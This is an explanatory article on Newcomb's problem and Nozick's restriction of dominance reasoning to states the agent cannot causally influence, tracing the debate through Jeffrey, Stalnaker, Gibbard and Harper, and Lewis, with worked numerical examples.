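# Nozick's restriction of dominance to causally independent states

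## Newcomb's problem and the two principles that conflict in it

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose among acts when she is unsure of their results. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". One of the two principles, dominance, rules out any act that does worse than some alternative however the world turns out to be. The other, the maximisation of expected utility, selects the act with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. Both principles seem almost undeniable, and they agree in most decisions, but in Newcomb's problem they conflict. Nozick tentatively proposed allowing dominance reasoning whenever the act does not influence which state of the world obtains, even if the act is evidence about that state. He was reacting to a restriction he had suggested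 earlier, which allowed dominance reasoning only when the states are probabilistically independent of the act.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the problem. Nozick heard it in 1963 from Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, a friend of Newcomb's. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), this happened at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". He discussed the puzzle in his doctoral dissertation and thought about it on and off for five years before he published the essay.

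### The boxes

Suppose you have enormous confidence in a being's power to predict your choices. It has often predicted them, never wrongly so far as you know, and it has often been right about other people in the situation you now face. Nozick later restated the problem in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a Scientific American column that consists mostly of Nozick's remarks. He suggested thinking of the being as a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of terrestrial psychology and who measures the state of your brain before making a prediction.

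There are two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. Before you choose, a being predicts your choice and then either puts the $1,000,000 in the second box or leaves it empty. It puts the money in if it predicts that you will take only the second box. It leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will take both, or that you will let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide. You know all this, the being knows that you know it, and so on.

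Later writers, such as Schmidtz and Wright in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), usually make the first box transparent because it makes the story easier to tell. They call the second "the opaque box". Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

| | The being predicted one box (million in the opaque box) | The being predicted both boxes (opaque box empty) |
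|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing rests on the being's record of accurate predictions. It has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1,000,000 if you take only the opaque one. The case for two-boxing is that the million is already either in the box or not, and you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes in either case. If the million is there, you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, you get $1,000 instead of nothing.

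People disagree about which of these is right. Of the first 148 letters from Scientific American readers trying to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both, by Nozick's count in Gardner's column. The rest proposed some form of cheating, or held that the conditions of the problem, or the predictor itself, were impossible. But choosing one side does not refute the argument for the other. Nozick said in his 1991 lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* that the task is also to understand precisely what is wrong with one of the two arguments.

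### States, dominance and two kinds of average

The *acts* are the options open to the agent. A *state* is a way the world may be, and a *partition* is a set of states, exactly one of which must hold. The states must be detailed enough that an act and a state together determine the *outcome*, meaning everything the agent cares about. The *utility* of an outcome is a number representing how much she wants it. One act *dominates* another, relative to a partition, if it has the better outcome in every state of that partition. In the table above, two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

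Dominance needs no probabilities, but expected utility does, and there is more than one way to supply them. The statistician Leonard Savage, in work of 1954, attached a single probability to each state, P(S), which stands for how confident the agent is that the state obtains. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A and Sₙ).

In a textbook chapter on decision theory, Titelbaum illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 0 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home has a utility of −10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. At a 30% chance of rain, carrying it has an expected utility of −0.7 and leaving it has an expected utility of −3, so a rational agent carries it.

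Savage's formula has dominance built in. It gives each column of the table one weight, which is the same for every act. If one act has the larger number in every column, its weighted average must be larger too, whatever the weights are.

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), changed the weights. In place of P(S) he put P(S|A), the probability of the state *given* the act, which is how likely the agent takes the state to be on the supposition that she performs A:

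EU(A) = P(S₁|A) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ|A) × u(A and Sₙ).

*Conditional expected utility* weights each outcome by the probability of its state given the act, so the weights can differ from one act to another. Dominance therefore no longer guarantees a higher expected utility. An act can have the better outcome in every state and still have the lower average if, given that act, the states with poor outcomes are much more probable.

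That is what happens with the boxes. Nozick spoke only of enormous confidence in the being, but Schmidtz and Wright put a figure on it and let the predictor be right 90% of the time. Treating utility as proportional to money, the sums are:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Let p be the probability that the prediction is correct, the same for either choice. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000p + $1,001,000(1 − p), or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. The first exceeds the second when p is greater than 0.5005, though the cutoff changes if utility is not proportional to money. Many of the Scientific American correspondents did this calculation and, Nozick remarked, saw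 no problem.

The phrase "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. Jeffrey's formula needs the probability of the prediction given the act, but a track record might more naturally give the probability of the act given the prediction. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with showing that the two can differ. Suppose the being predicts one box for ten people and both boxes for ninety, and is right for nine in ten people in each group. Nine people from each group then take one box, so only half of the one-boxers find a million in it. The usual version of the problem avoids this ambiguity by stipulating the probability of the prediction given the act.

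### Where dominance goes wrong

Nobody can defend dominance without restriction, because it gives terrible advice in some ordinary cases. This is a problem for a committed two-boxer, who might answer that the conflict between dominance and Jeffrey's formula, which is an average, counts only against the formula.

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe a case adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist tells her that if she pays him $10, her windscreen will be unbroken when she returns, but that otherwise he will smash it. She has excellent reason to believe him. A new windscreen costs $1,000.

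| | Windscreen unbroken on return | Windscreen broken on return |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing is $10 better in each column, so it dominates, but it is foolish because it causes the windscreen to be smashed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does not study.

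Suppose the moviegoer refuses to pay and comes back to a broken windscreen. Reading up the right-hand column, she may console herself that paying would have left her another $10 out of pocket. But if she had paid, the windscreen would have been intact, and her outcome would have been the −$10 in the other column. Spencer and Wells make the general point that the actual state fixes the value of the act the agent performs, but need not fix the value of an act she passes up, since a different state might have obtained if she had performed it.

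Jeffrey's formula handles this case correctly. Suppose the windscreen has a 5% chance of being broken if she pays and a 95% chance if she refuses. Paying then has an expected value of −$60, and refusing has an expected value of −$950. Paying would still be better with a much less reliable extortionist, as long as the chance of a broken windscreen was more than one percentage point higher given refusal than given payment.

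Jeffrey's own example was nuclear deterrence, where the stakes are higher and the answer less obvious. A nation must decide whether to arm, knowing that its rival will follow suit. War is worse with nuclear weapons than without them, and so is peace, given the risk of accidents. Disarming therefore dominates. In the version that Titelbaum works through, arming has a utility of −100 in war and 0 in peace, and disarming has −50 in war and 50 in peace. A believer in deterrence thinks war has a 10% chance if both sides arm and an 80% chance if they do not. On those figures, arming has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. Many people would reject the believer's probabilities, but they cannot settle the dispute by pointing out that disarming is better in both war and peace, because the dispute is about how likely war is under each choice.

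A second weakness of dominance is that it depends on how one divides the possibilities into states. In Newcomb's problem, the states could be "the million is there" and "the million is not there", but they could equally be "your choice was predicted correctly" and "your choice was predicted incorrectly". Exactly one of the latter two must be true, and each, together with your act, settles how much money you get.

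| | The being predicted correctly | The being predicted incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This table has the same four outcomes with the bottom row reversed, and now neither act dominates, because one-boxing is better in the left column and two-boxing is better in the right. Calling two-boxing "dominant" therefore means little without specifying the partition of states. Two-boxers need to explain why we should reason from the first table, and one-boxers why we should reason from the second. If the dominance principle is to remain usable, it needs a condition on the states that identifies the partitions where it is reliable.

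### The first repair

An obvious condition on dominance reasoning is that the states be independent of the acts, as Savage required. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes several kinds of independence. The weakest is logical independence, which requires only that every combination of act and state be possible. This is too weak, because the moviegoer's case meets it (she could pay and still find her windscreen broken), yet she would still go wrong by following dominance.

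Probabilistic independence is stronger than causal independence. A state is probabilistically independent of the acts if its probability is the same given each of them, that is, if P(S|A) = P(S|B) for any acts A and B. The first repair of dominance allows an agent to reason by dominance if and only if the states are probabilistically independent of her acts. Otherwise, she should maximise conditional expected utility.

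Nozick suggested this repair in his 1963 dissertation, with some reservations because of Newcomb's example, and Jeffrey suggested it in his book two years later. In his 1991 lecture, Nozick recalled that he had already called for conditional probabilities in the dissertation, though he wrote out the formula only for the two acts under discussion. The general formula is Jeffrey's. In his 1969 essay, Nozick presented the repair as having some merit before rejecting it.

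Under this restriction, the moviegoer reaches a sensible decision. The probability that her windscreen ends up broken depends heavily on whether she pays, so she may not appeal to dominance. She compares the expected utilities instead and pays the $10.

Newcomb's problem can be set out in two tables. In the first, the states are whether or not the million is in the opaque box. If the being is 90% accurate, the million has a 90% chance of being there if the agent takes only that box and a 10% chance if she takes both. The states are therefore not probabilistically independent of the acts, so she may not use dominance, even though two-boxing dominates. In the second table, the states are whether or not the being predicted correctly. These are probabilistically independent of the acts, since the being has a 90% chance of being right whichever choice she makes, but neither act dominates. She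 is left with conditional expected utility, which in both tables is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

If one-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility, two-boxing cannot dominate relative to any partition whose states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Under such a partition, the weights in Jeffrey's formula are the same for every act, so the formula reduces to Savage's and a dominant act must have the higher expected utility. Since conditional expected utility does not change with the partition, that act would have the higher conditional expected utility under every other partition too. Restricting dominance to probabilistically independent states therefore prevents the two principles from conflicting, because dominance then recommends only acts that conditional expected utility would recommend anyway.

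The shortcut sometimes leads to taking both boxes. If the being is right exactly half the time, its prediction is probabilistically independent of your choice, so dominance applies to the first table. The average payoff is also higher for both boxes ($501,000) than for one ($500,000). But the predictor in Newcomb's problem is meant to be better than chance. If it is right nine times in ten, an agent who follows the repaired rule takes only the opaque box and leaves the $1,000.

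## Nozick's argument that influence is what matters

Nozick rejected the probabilistic restriction because it forbids dominance reasoning in a case where he thought such reasoning was plainly right. The case involves no predictor or boxes.

### The inherited disease

A man knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. One of them died of an inherited disease, and any child of his will die of it too. That man also had an inherited tendency to choose an academic life. The other man had neither the disease nor the tendency. The son must decide whether to become an academic or a professional athlete. He would rather be an academic whether or not he will get the disease, but he cares much more about escaping it than about his career.

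Some illustrative utilities show how the two principles come apart.

| | His father had the disease | His father did not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Become an academic | 10 | 100 |
| Become an athlete | 0 | 90 |

The academic life is better by 10 in each column, so it dominates. But the son's choice is evidence about his parentage. Suppose there is an 80% chance that his father had the disease if he becomes an academic, and a 20% chance if he becomes an athlete. The academic life then has a conditional expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, and the athletic life has 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 90 = 72. Under the repaired rule, he cannot appeal to dominance because the states are not probabilistically independent of his acts. He must maximize conditional expected utility and become an athlete.

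Schmidtz and Wright recount that Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, because nothing the son does now can make it less likely that the sick man fathered him. If he is that man's son, becoming an athlete leaves him with the disease and a career he likes less. Choosing athletics would give him reason to be optimistic about his health but would not improve it.

The moviegoer who refuses to pay the extortionist also picks a dominant act with the lower conditional expected utility, and she is foolish to do so. The probabilities don't distinguish her case from the son's, since in both the bad state is much more likely given the dominant act. But her payment would keep the windscreen intact, whereas his career has no effect on who his father is. Nozick concluded that the use of dominance depends on whether the act influences which state obtains, and that a merely probabilistic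 link between the two is not enough to rule it out.

Schmidtz and Wright add an example in which the statistics stay the same and only the causal story changes. John Calvin said that the devout go to heaven. If they go because they are devout, anyone who wants to go to heaven has a good reason to be devout. But perhaps God has already decided whom to save, and an urge to be devout is a side effect of having been chosen. In that case, someone who would have more fun at parties gains nothing by staying home to pray.

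### The vaccine and the two brothers

Nozick used two further examples to support the same conclusion, one of which concerns a vaccine. As in the disease case, one act dominates while an argument from probabilities favours the other, and Nozick thought it clear that the person should choose the dominant act.

The other example is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard case in game theory. Two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Schmidtz and Wright give the dilemma the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, which makes the likeness easy to see. One player's payoffs are as follows.

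| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's version, the players are brothers, and a gene disposes its carriers to perform the dominant act, defecting. Each brother can treat his own choice as evidence about his genes, and so about his brother's genes and what his brother will do. Nozick remarked in a note that the evidence weakens a little along this chain. A brother who defects can be almost certain that he has the gene, and somewhat less certain, though still almost certain, that his brother will defect too.

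Suppose that both brothers carry the gene in half of these pairs and neither does in the other half. Carriers defect 95% of the time and non-carriers 5% of the time, and once we know whether a pair carries the gene, one brother's choice provides no further information about the other's. A brother who defects is then 95% likely to be a carrier, so the chance that his brother defects too is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. By the same reasoning, if he cooperates, the chance that his brother cooperates is also 90.5%. Cooperating therefore has a conditional expected value of $905,000, and defecting has one of $96,000.

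Despite that difference, Nozick held that the argument from probabilities should not persuade either brother to cooperate. If one brother cooperates, that does not cause the other to cooperate. Their choices are correlated because they have a common cause, the gene, much as the son's health and his taste for academic work in the disease case both depend on who his father is.

The brothers' case also shows that the argument does not depend on the state being in the past, as paternity is in the disease case. The second brother could choose a week after the first. As long as he does not find out what the first brother did, the first has no more influence over the second's choice than the son has over his own parentage.

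### Four kinds of decision

Nozick classified decisions by whether the acts influence which state obtains and by whether one act dominates. The table gives his prescription for each of the four cases in which the probabilities of the states differ from one act to another.

| | One act dominates | No act dominates |
|---|---|---|
| The acts influence which state obtains | (I) Maximise conditional expected utility | (II) Maximise conditional expected utility |
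| The acts do not influence which state obtains | (III) Choose the dominant act | (IV) Do not maximise conditional expected utility |

The moviegoer's decision belongs to case (I). A student's decision about whether to study could belong to case (II) if he would regret failing without having tried but would rather not have bothered if he was going to pass. Neither act dominates, and studying makes him more likely to pass, so he should use the conditional probabilities. The son's choice of career and the brothers' dilemma belong to case (III).

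Nozick observed that some existing theories needed revision if these distinctions were correct. Savage recommended dominance without restriction, which gives the wrong answer in case (I), and he seemed to have deliberately left himself no way to distinguish that case from the others. Jeffrey recommended maximising conditional expected utility in every case, which Nozick thought wrong in cases (III) and (IV). Jeffrey thought it a virtue of his theory that it did without certain notions, but Nozick suspected that they were needed to tell the cases apart.

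Case (IV) matters most for judging how close Nozick came to the theories that followed. He rejected conditional expected utility for every decision in which the acts have no influence on the states and the conditional probabilities differ, not only for those where it conflicts with dominance. The narrower objection would have made his proposal a special exception for dominant acts.

A small change to the disease case shows why he needed to. Suppose the son finds that he would enjoy sport a little more than he had thought, so that a healthy life as an athlete is worth 101 to him instead of 90. The academic life no longer dominates, because athletics is now better by 1 if he is healthy. Conditional expected utility favours athletics by 80.8 to 28, but only because it assigns the disease a probability of 80% if he becomes an academic and 20% if he becomes an athlete. If he used 50% for both,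 the academic life would be better by 55 to 50.5. The evidence about his father was no reason to become an athlete when the academic life dominated, and it is hard to see how a slightly greater liking for sport could make it a reason.

The natural remedy is to give each state the same weight in both rows. The son then has to decide what the weight should be, because the academic life is better only if the chance of disease is greater than one in eleven. He did not need this probability when he reasoned by dominance. Nozick referred readers to work on choosing when probabilities are unknown or ambiguous, including a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg, and left detailed principles for a fuller investigation.

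Nozick saw that evidential weights are wrong for states the agent cannot influence, even when no act dominates. Later theories added general formulas for calculating expected utility without those weights. Robert Stalnaker proposed one in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis published others in the early 1980s. If the agent cannot influence a state, all of these formulas give it the same probability whichever act she is considering.

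### Choosing between the two tables

Under the rule that emerges from the disease case, an agent may choose an act because it dominates relative to a partition, provided that her choice does not influence which state in that partition obtains, even if the choice is strong evidence about the state. If her acts do influence the states, she should maximise conditional expected utility.

This gives two-boxers the reason they needed to prefer one table over the other. The agent cannot influence whether the million is in the box, so she may apply dominance to the table whose states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there". In that table, dominance favours taking both boxes.

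The agent cannot change the prediction, but given what is in the box, her choice determines whether it was correct. Suppose the million is in the box. The prediction was then correct if she takes only that box and incorrect if she takes both. The states in the second table are therefore probabilistically independent of her acts but not causally independent of them.

The same objection applies if the states in the brothers' dilemma are "my brother plays as I do" and "my brother plays differently". Neither act dominates with these states, but given what his brother does, a player's own choice determines whether they match.

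Nozick had examined this kind of relabelling while discussing the probabilistic restriction. "The being is right" is equivalent to "either I take one box and the million is there, or I take both and it is not", so the agent's act is part of the definition of the state. Suppose the contents of the box are probabilistically independent of the choice, and the million is there with probability q. The being is then right with probability q if the agent takes one box, and with probability 1 − q if she takes both. These probabilities differ unless q is one half, so the relabelled states usually fail the probabilistic test.

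In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the relabelled states pass that test and the contents of the box fail it. Nozick's restriction excludes the relabelled states whatever the probabilities are, because switching acts while the contents stay fixed always changes whether the prediction is correct.

### The verdict and the challenge to one-boxers

All this assumes that the choice has no influence on what is in the box. Nozick granted that you should take only the opaque box if causation can run backwards in time, so that your choice brings about the earlier prediction. He thought the same if the being looks into the future and sees what you are doing, so that it is no more likely to be wrong than somebody standing beside you at the time. He added in a note that backward influence might be the only way to defend refusing to use dominance in some of these decisions.

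He then ruled it out by stipulation. The being examines you with complicated apparatus some time before you choose, and uses a theory to predict your choice from the state you are in. That state helps explain both the prediction and your later decision, but your decision does not help explain the prediction. Newcomb's problem therefore has the same kind of common cause as the disease case.

Nozick wrote, "I believe that one should take what is in both boxes", but he feared that his argument would not convince the one-boxers, and he suspected that an adequate solution would go much deeper than his essay did. He assumed one-boxers would agree that the person in the vaccine case and the brothers in the prisoner's dilemma should choose the dominant act despite the argument from probabilities. So he asked them what makes it right to reject dominance in Newcomb's problem but follow it in the other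 two cases.

The challenge is strong because one-boxers cannot answer it by appealing to the being's accuracy. The brothers' choices could be as closely correlated as the prediction and the choice of boxes. A one-boxer who relies on the correlation alone must also tell the brothers to cooperate. Some accept this, and the others need to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

Nozick recognised that he shared the burden of argument with his opponents. Someone who argues from a clear case to a less clear one should explain the difference in clarity, since whatever makes the second case less clear might also be a reason to decide it differently. His explanation was that people find it hard to stop feeling that they influence the contents of the box. The million is there because the being believed that you would take one box, so your act is part of the explanation, but only as the content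 of a belief, and a belief can be about an act that never takes place. Similarly, if a shopkeeper orders umbrellas because she expects rain, her expectation is what puts them in stock, whether or not it rains.

The explanation is plausible, but Nozick admitted that his intuitions were fragile. He wrote in a note that he had briefly felt he had "succeeded too well" in constructing the vaccine case, and that perhaps the person in it should perform the non-dominant act after all. This matters because the challenge works only on people who are surer of their judgement about the comparison cases than of their judgement about the boxes.

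### Nozick's reservations

Nozick admitted in another note that the disease case has a flaw. The son knows that he prefers the academic life, and that preference ought to be as good a sign of the inherited tendency as choosing it would be. If he then becomes an athlete only because he has calculated the expected utilities, his choice hardly suggests that he lacks the tendency.

Once the son takes his preference into account, the two principles may stop conflicting. Suppose this preference makes him 80% confident that his father had the disease, and his choice of career gives him no further evidence. The expected utility of the academic life is still 28, but that of the athletic life is now 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 90 = 18. Both principles then favour the academic life, so the example no longer counts against conditional expected utility.

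Nozick said that to restore the conflict, the tendency would have to show itself in the son's decisions and not in his preferences. The son would also have to be unlikely to have the tendency if he decided on athletics, even if he did so because of the expected utilities. Nozick was not sure how to work out the details coherently.

Ellery Eells later defended conditional expected utility with a similar idea. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Eells held that a common cause can affect a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she is aware of those, she learns nothing more about the cause from her act, and maximising conditional expected utility also means taking both boxes. If Eells is right, Nozick's examples do not refute Jeffrey's formula, though Nozick may still be right about which act to choose.

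The rule also gives no guidance to someone who is unsure whether she has any influence, because Nozick's four cases depend on whether the acts actually influence the states. Schmidtz and Wright discuss the hypothesis, associated with the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a single gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Someone who enjoyed smoking and knew the hypothesis was true could smoke on grounds of dominance. But if she thinks smoking may itself cause cancer, she cannot treat "I will get cancer" as a state beyond her influence. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that someone who cannot rule out an influence on the prediction in Newcomb's problem likewise has reason to take only the opaque box.

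Complications arise even when she does know. Nozick considered only choices between two acts, and he set aside decisions in which some acts influence the states and others do not. With three acts, an agent might compare one pair by dominance and another by conditional expected utility, and the results might not form a ranking. She could find A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Nozick called such problems "obvious and messy" and postponed them.

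Nozick's most serious omission was an account of influence. He used "influence" and "affect" without explanation, often interchangeably, and acknowledged this himself. He expected that a careful study of cases with many acts, some of which influence the states to different degrees, would show his quick general statements to be, strictly speaking, incorrect. But he wrote that "going into these details would necessitate going into these details", and did not pursue them.

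## How causal independence was built into expected utility

Nozick argued that conditional probabilities are the wrong weights for states an agent cannot influence, but he gave no formula with better ones. Stalnaker proposed one in his *Letter to David Lewis*, which he wrote on 21 May 1972, having just come across Nozick's puzzle, and published in 1980.

### Stalnaker's letter

Stalnaker suggested weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional. Write A □→ S for "if I were to do A, S would obtain". *Causal expected utility* is then

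U(A) = P(A □→ S₁) × u(A and S₁) + … + P(A □→ Sₙ) × u(A and Sₙ).

The only change from Jeffrey's formula is that P(A □→ S) replaces P(S|A). Stalnaker's reason was that someone deliberating wants to compare what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did another. If P(S|A) is higher than P(S), she regards A as evidence for S, but she need not think that A helps to bring S about. Stalnaker wrote that when A is merely evidence for a desirable S, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing A, since the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that she was not changing the facts.

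When an act influences the state and isn't also evidence about it in some other way, the two probabilities are equal. The moviegoer's figures therefore stay the same, and she still pays the extortionist. In Newcomb's problem the probabilities differ, and the new formula ranks taking both boxes higher, as dominance does. Stalnaker concluded that the principle of expected utility could apply universally after all.

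He added that once you have taken both boxes, you should bet that you will not get the million, because your choice is good evidence that the box is empty. If you had taken only one box, you should have bet that you would get it. But this is no reason to wish you had taken one box, since that would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

### Gibbard and Harper's two utilities

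The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's idea and made it public in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 and came out in a book in 1978. They called the two kinds of expected utility V and U. V is conditional expected utility, which they regarded as a measure of an act's value as news, or how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to perform it. U, Stalnaker's quantity, measures how effective the act is in getting the agent what she wants. They held that a rational agent maximises U.

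They also defined causal independence, which Nozick had used without explaining. In their definition, which Dorst (2013) sets out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, a state S is *causally independent* of the choice between acts A and B if and only if A □→ S and B □→ S have the same truth value. This means that either S would obtain whichever act the agent performed, or it would obtain after neither.

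Their case for two-boxing follows from this definition. The million is already in the box or not, so its presence is causally independent of the choice. "If I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" are therefore both true or both false. The agent knows this, so she must give them the same probability, p. With utility proportional to money,

- one box: U = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
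- both boxes: U = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the probability p that the million is there. The predictor's accuracy affects p but not this difference. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent is almost sure that she will take both boxes. She then thinks p is about 10%, which makes one box worth about $100,000 and both boxes worth about $101,000. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, p is one half and the figures are $500,000 and $501,000.

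The derivation requires reading the conditionals as holding the past fixed while varying the act. If the agent instead reads "if I took one box" as implying that the being had predicted it, the conditional is a *backtracking counterfactual*, and the two probabilities are no longer equal. Gibbard and Harper's definition therefore explains influence only as well as we understand the conditionals, and one-boxers have used this point in their arguments.

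### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Stalnaker's formula also requires that, for any act, exactly one of the conditionals about what would follow is true. Otherwise the weights won't add up to 1. This requirement is doubtful when the result is a matter of chance. Suppose you have a fair coin in your pocket that you do not toss. A world where you toss it and it lands heads seems no nearer to ours than one where it lands tails, so there is no reason for just one of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" to be true. Fusco explains in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that Lewis thought this objection decisive.

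The formula could then permit a purchase that is sure to lose money. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines paying $100 for a ticket that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if it is indeterminate which you would lose, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. If you are sure of that, both have probability zero, and the formula gives buying the ticket a value of zero. Refusing also has a value of zero, so the formula permits you to buy.

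Lewis avoided this in 1981 by moving the causal information into the states. A *dependency hypothesis* is a complete account of which of the things that matter to the agent her present act would affect, and in what way. Where chance is involved, it specifies what the chances would be after each act. For the ticket, the relevant hypothesis is that buying would give you an even chance of losing $99 or $100, so buying has a value of −$99.50. The agent usually does not know which dependency hypothesis is true, so she averages over them:

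U(A) = P(K₁) × u(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × u(A and Kₙ).

This has the same form as Savage's formula, with one weight per column, but Lewis required each column to be a dependency hypothesis. A dependency hypothesis describes the agent's influence over other things, and she has no influence over which hypothesis is true. Every decision therefore has a partition into causally independent states, even one like the moviegoer's, where the act makes a great difference. Her states become "the windscreen survives only if I pay", "it survives either way" and "it breaks either way". Refusing to pay is $10 better in the last two but $990 worse in the first, so it no longer dominates.

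Brian Skyrms had already proposed a similar formula. Each of its states fully specifies the factors outside the agent's influence, and the formula uses probabilities conditional on the act only within each state. Lewis wanted to show that the causal theories differed less than they seemed to. Gallow proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas always agree, and that both agree with Stalnaker's when it is determinate what would result from each act.

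### Causal dominance becomes a theorem

One act *causally dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every state of a partition that the agent knows to be causally independent of her choice. She gives each such state the same weight, P(S), whichever act she is considering. So if A causally dominates B,

U(A) − U(B) = P(S₁) × [u(A and S₁) − u(B and S₁)] + … + P(Sₙ) × [u(A and Sₙ) − u(B and Sₙ)].

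Every difference in square brackets is positive and the probabilities add up to 1, so the total is positive and B cannot maximise causal expected utility.

Nozick needed his rule to override an average that he thought led to bad choices. In the new theory, the rule is a shortcut to the same answer as the average. The probabilistic restriction that Nozick rejected had the same relation to Jeffrey's formula.

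### The uncertain smoker

The formula can also settle decisions where dominance gives no guidance. Stalnaker's letter describes a man who is deciding whether to smoke and thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer are equally likely. One is that a genetic disposition to cancer tends to accompany a nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. The other is that smoking sometimes causes cancer. If the genetic explanation is true, he has no independent way of finding out whether he has the nervous disposition.

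Stalnaker gave no figures, but some simple ones show how the theories differ. Let cancer cost the man 100 and the pleasure of smoking be worth 15. Under either explanation, he thinks he is as likely to smoke as not, and the chance of cancer is 30% for smokers and 10% for others. Conditional expected utility uses those rates directly:

- smoke: 15 − 0.3 × 100 = −15
- abstain: −0.1 × 100 = −10

So it favours abstaining. Causal expected utility needs the chance that he would get cancer if he smoked, and the chance that he would get it if he abstained. If smoking causes cancer, these are 30% and 10%. If the link is genetic, his choice makes no difference, and his chance of cancer is 20% either way, the average of the two rates. Giving each explanation half the weight, he has a 25% chance of cancer if he smokes and a 15% chance if he abstains:

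- smoke: 15 − 0.25 × 100 = −10
- abstain: −0.15 × 100 = −15

On these invented figures, he should therefore smoke. Dominance reasoning cannot establish this, as Lewis's way of setting out the decision shows. Assuming that smoking never prevents cancer, there are three possibilities, with their probabilities in brackets.

| | Cancer either way (15%) | Cancer only if he smokes (10%) | No cancer either way (75%) |
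|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −85 | −85 | 15 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 | 0 |

Smoking is better in two columns and much worse in the middle one, so the choice depends on how likely the middle one is. If q is his confidence that smoking causes cancer, smoking is better by 15 − 20q, so he should abstain once q passes 75%. At q = 0, he is sure that the link is genetic, and dominance would have been enough to settle the choice. At q = 1, abstaining comes out better on both the causal and conditional calculations.

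The same method quantifies Schmidtz and Wright's point about people who cannot rule out an influence on the prediction in Newcomb's problem. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing is $799,000 better if the choice influences the prediction, and two-boxing is $1,000 better if it does not. A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance of such an influence is greater than 1 in 800. Nozick's stipulation against backward influence matters so much because she should take both boxes only if she is very sure that her choice cannot affect the past.

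### What Nozick had and what he lacked

Nozick drew the central distinction between an act influencing a state and being evidence for it, and he saw that this distinction matters even when no act dominates. But he lacked a definition of influence and a formula that accounts for degrees of it.

His rule also goes wrong in some decisions where the agent knows she has influence. He recommended conditional expected utility for all of these, but Stalnaker pointed out that an act can have both a causal and a non-causal link to a state, and that the two can work against each other. Suppose an illness has a severe form and a mild form, which are equally common and which patients cannot tell apart. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 70% to 90% in mild ones. But the severe form gives people an urge to take the drug, so 90% of those who take it have the severe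 form, compared with 10% of those who do not take it.

Only 45% of those who take the drug recover, against 65% of those who go without. A patient who cares only about recovering and follows Nozick's rule literally will use conditional expected utility, because the drug influences recovery, and will refuse the drug. If he calculates causal expected utility instead, he uses a 65% chance of recovery if he takes the drug and a 45% chance if he does not. The drug helps everyone, so he should take it. Nozick had warned that his quick general statements would turn out to be incorrect in detail, and decisions of this kind show one way they are incorrect.

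### Two-boxers who reject causal dominance

One-boxers reject causal expected utility, so a two-boxer who cites it in the argument over Newcomb's problem is assuming what she needs to prove. Causal dominance seems to offer independent support for two-boxing because it uses no averages. But Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, argue that choosing a causally dominated act is sometimes rational.

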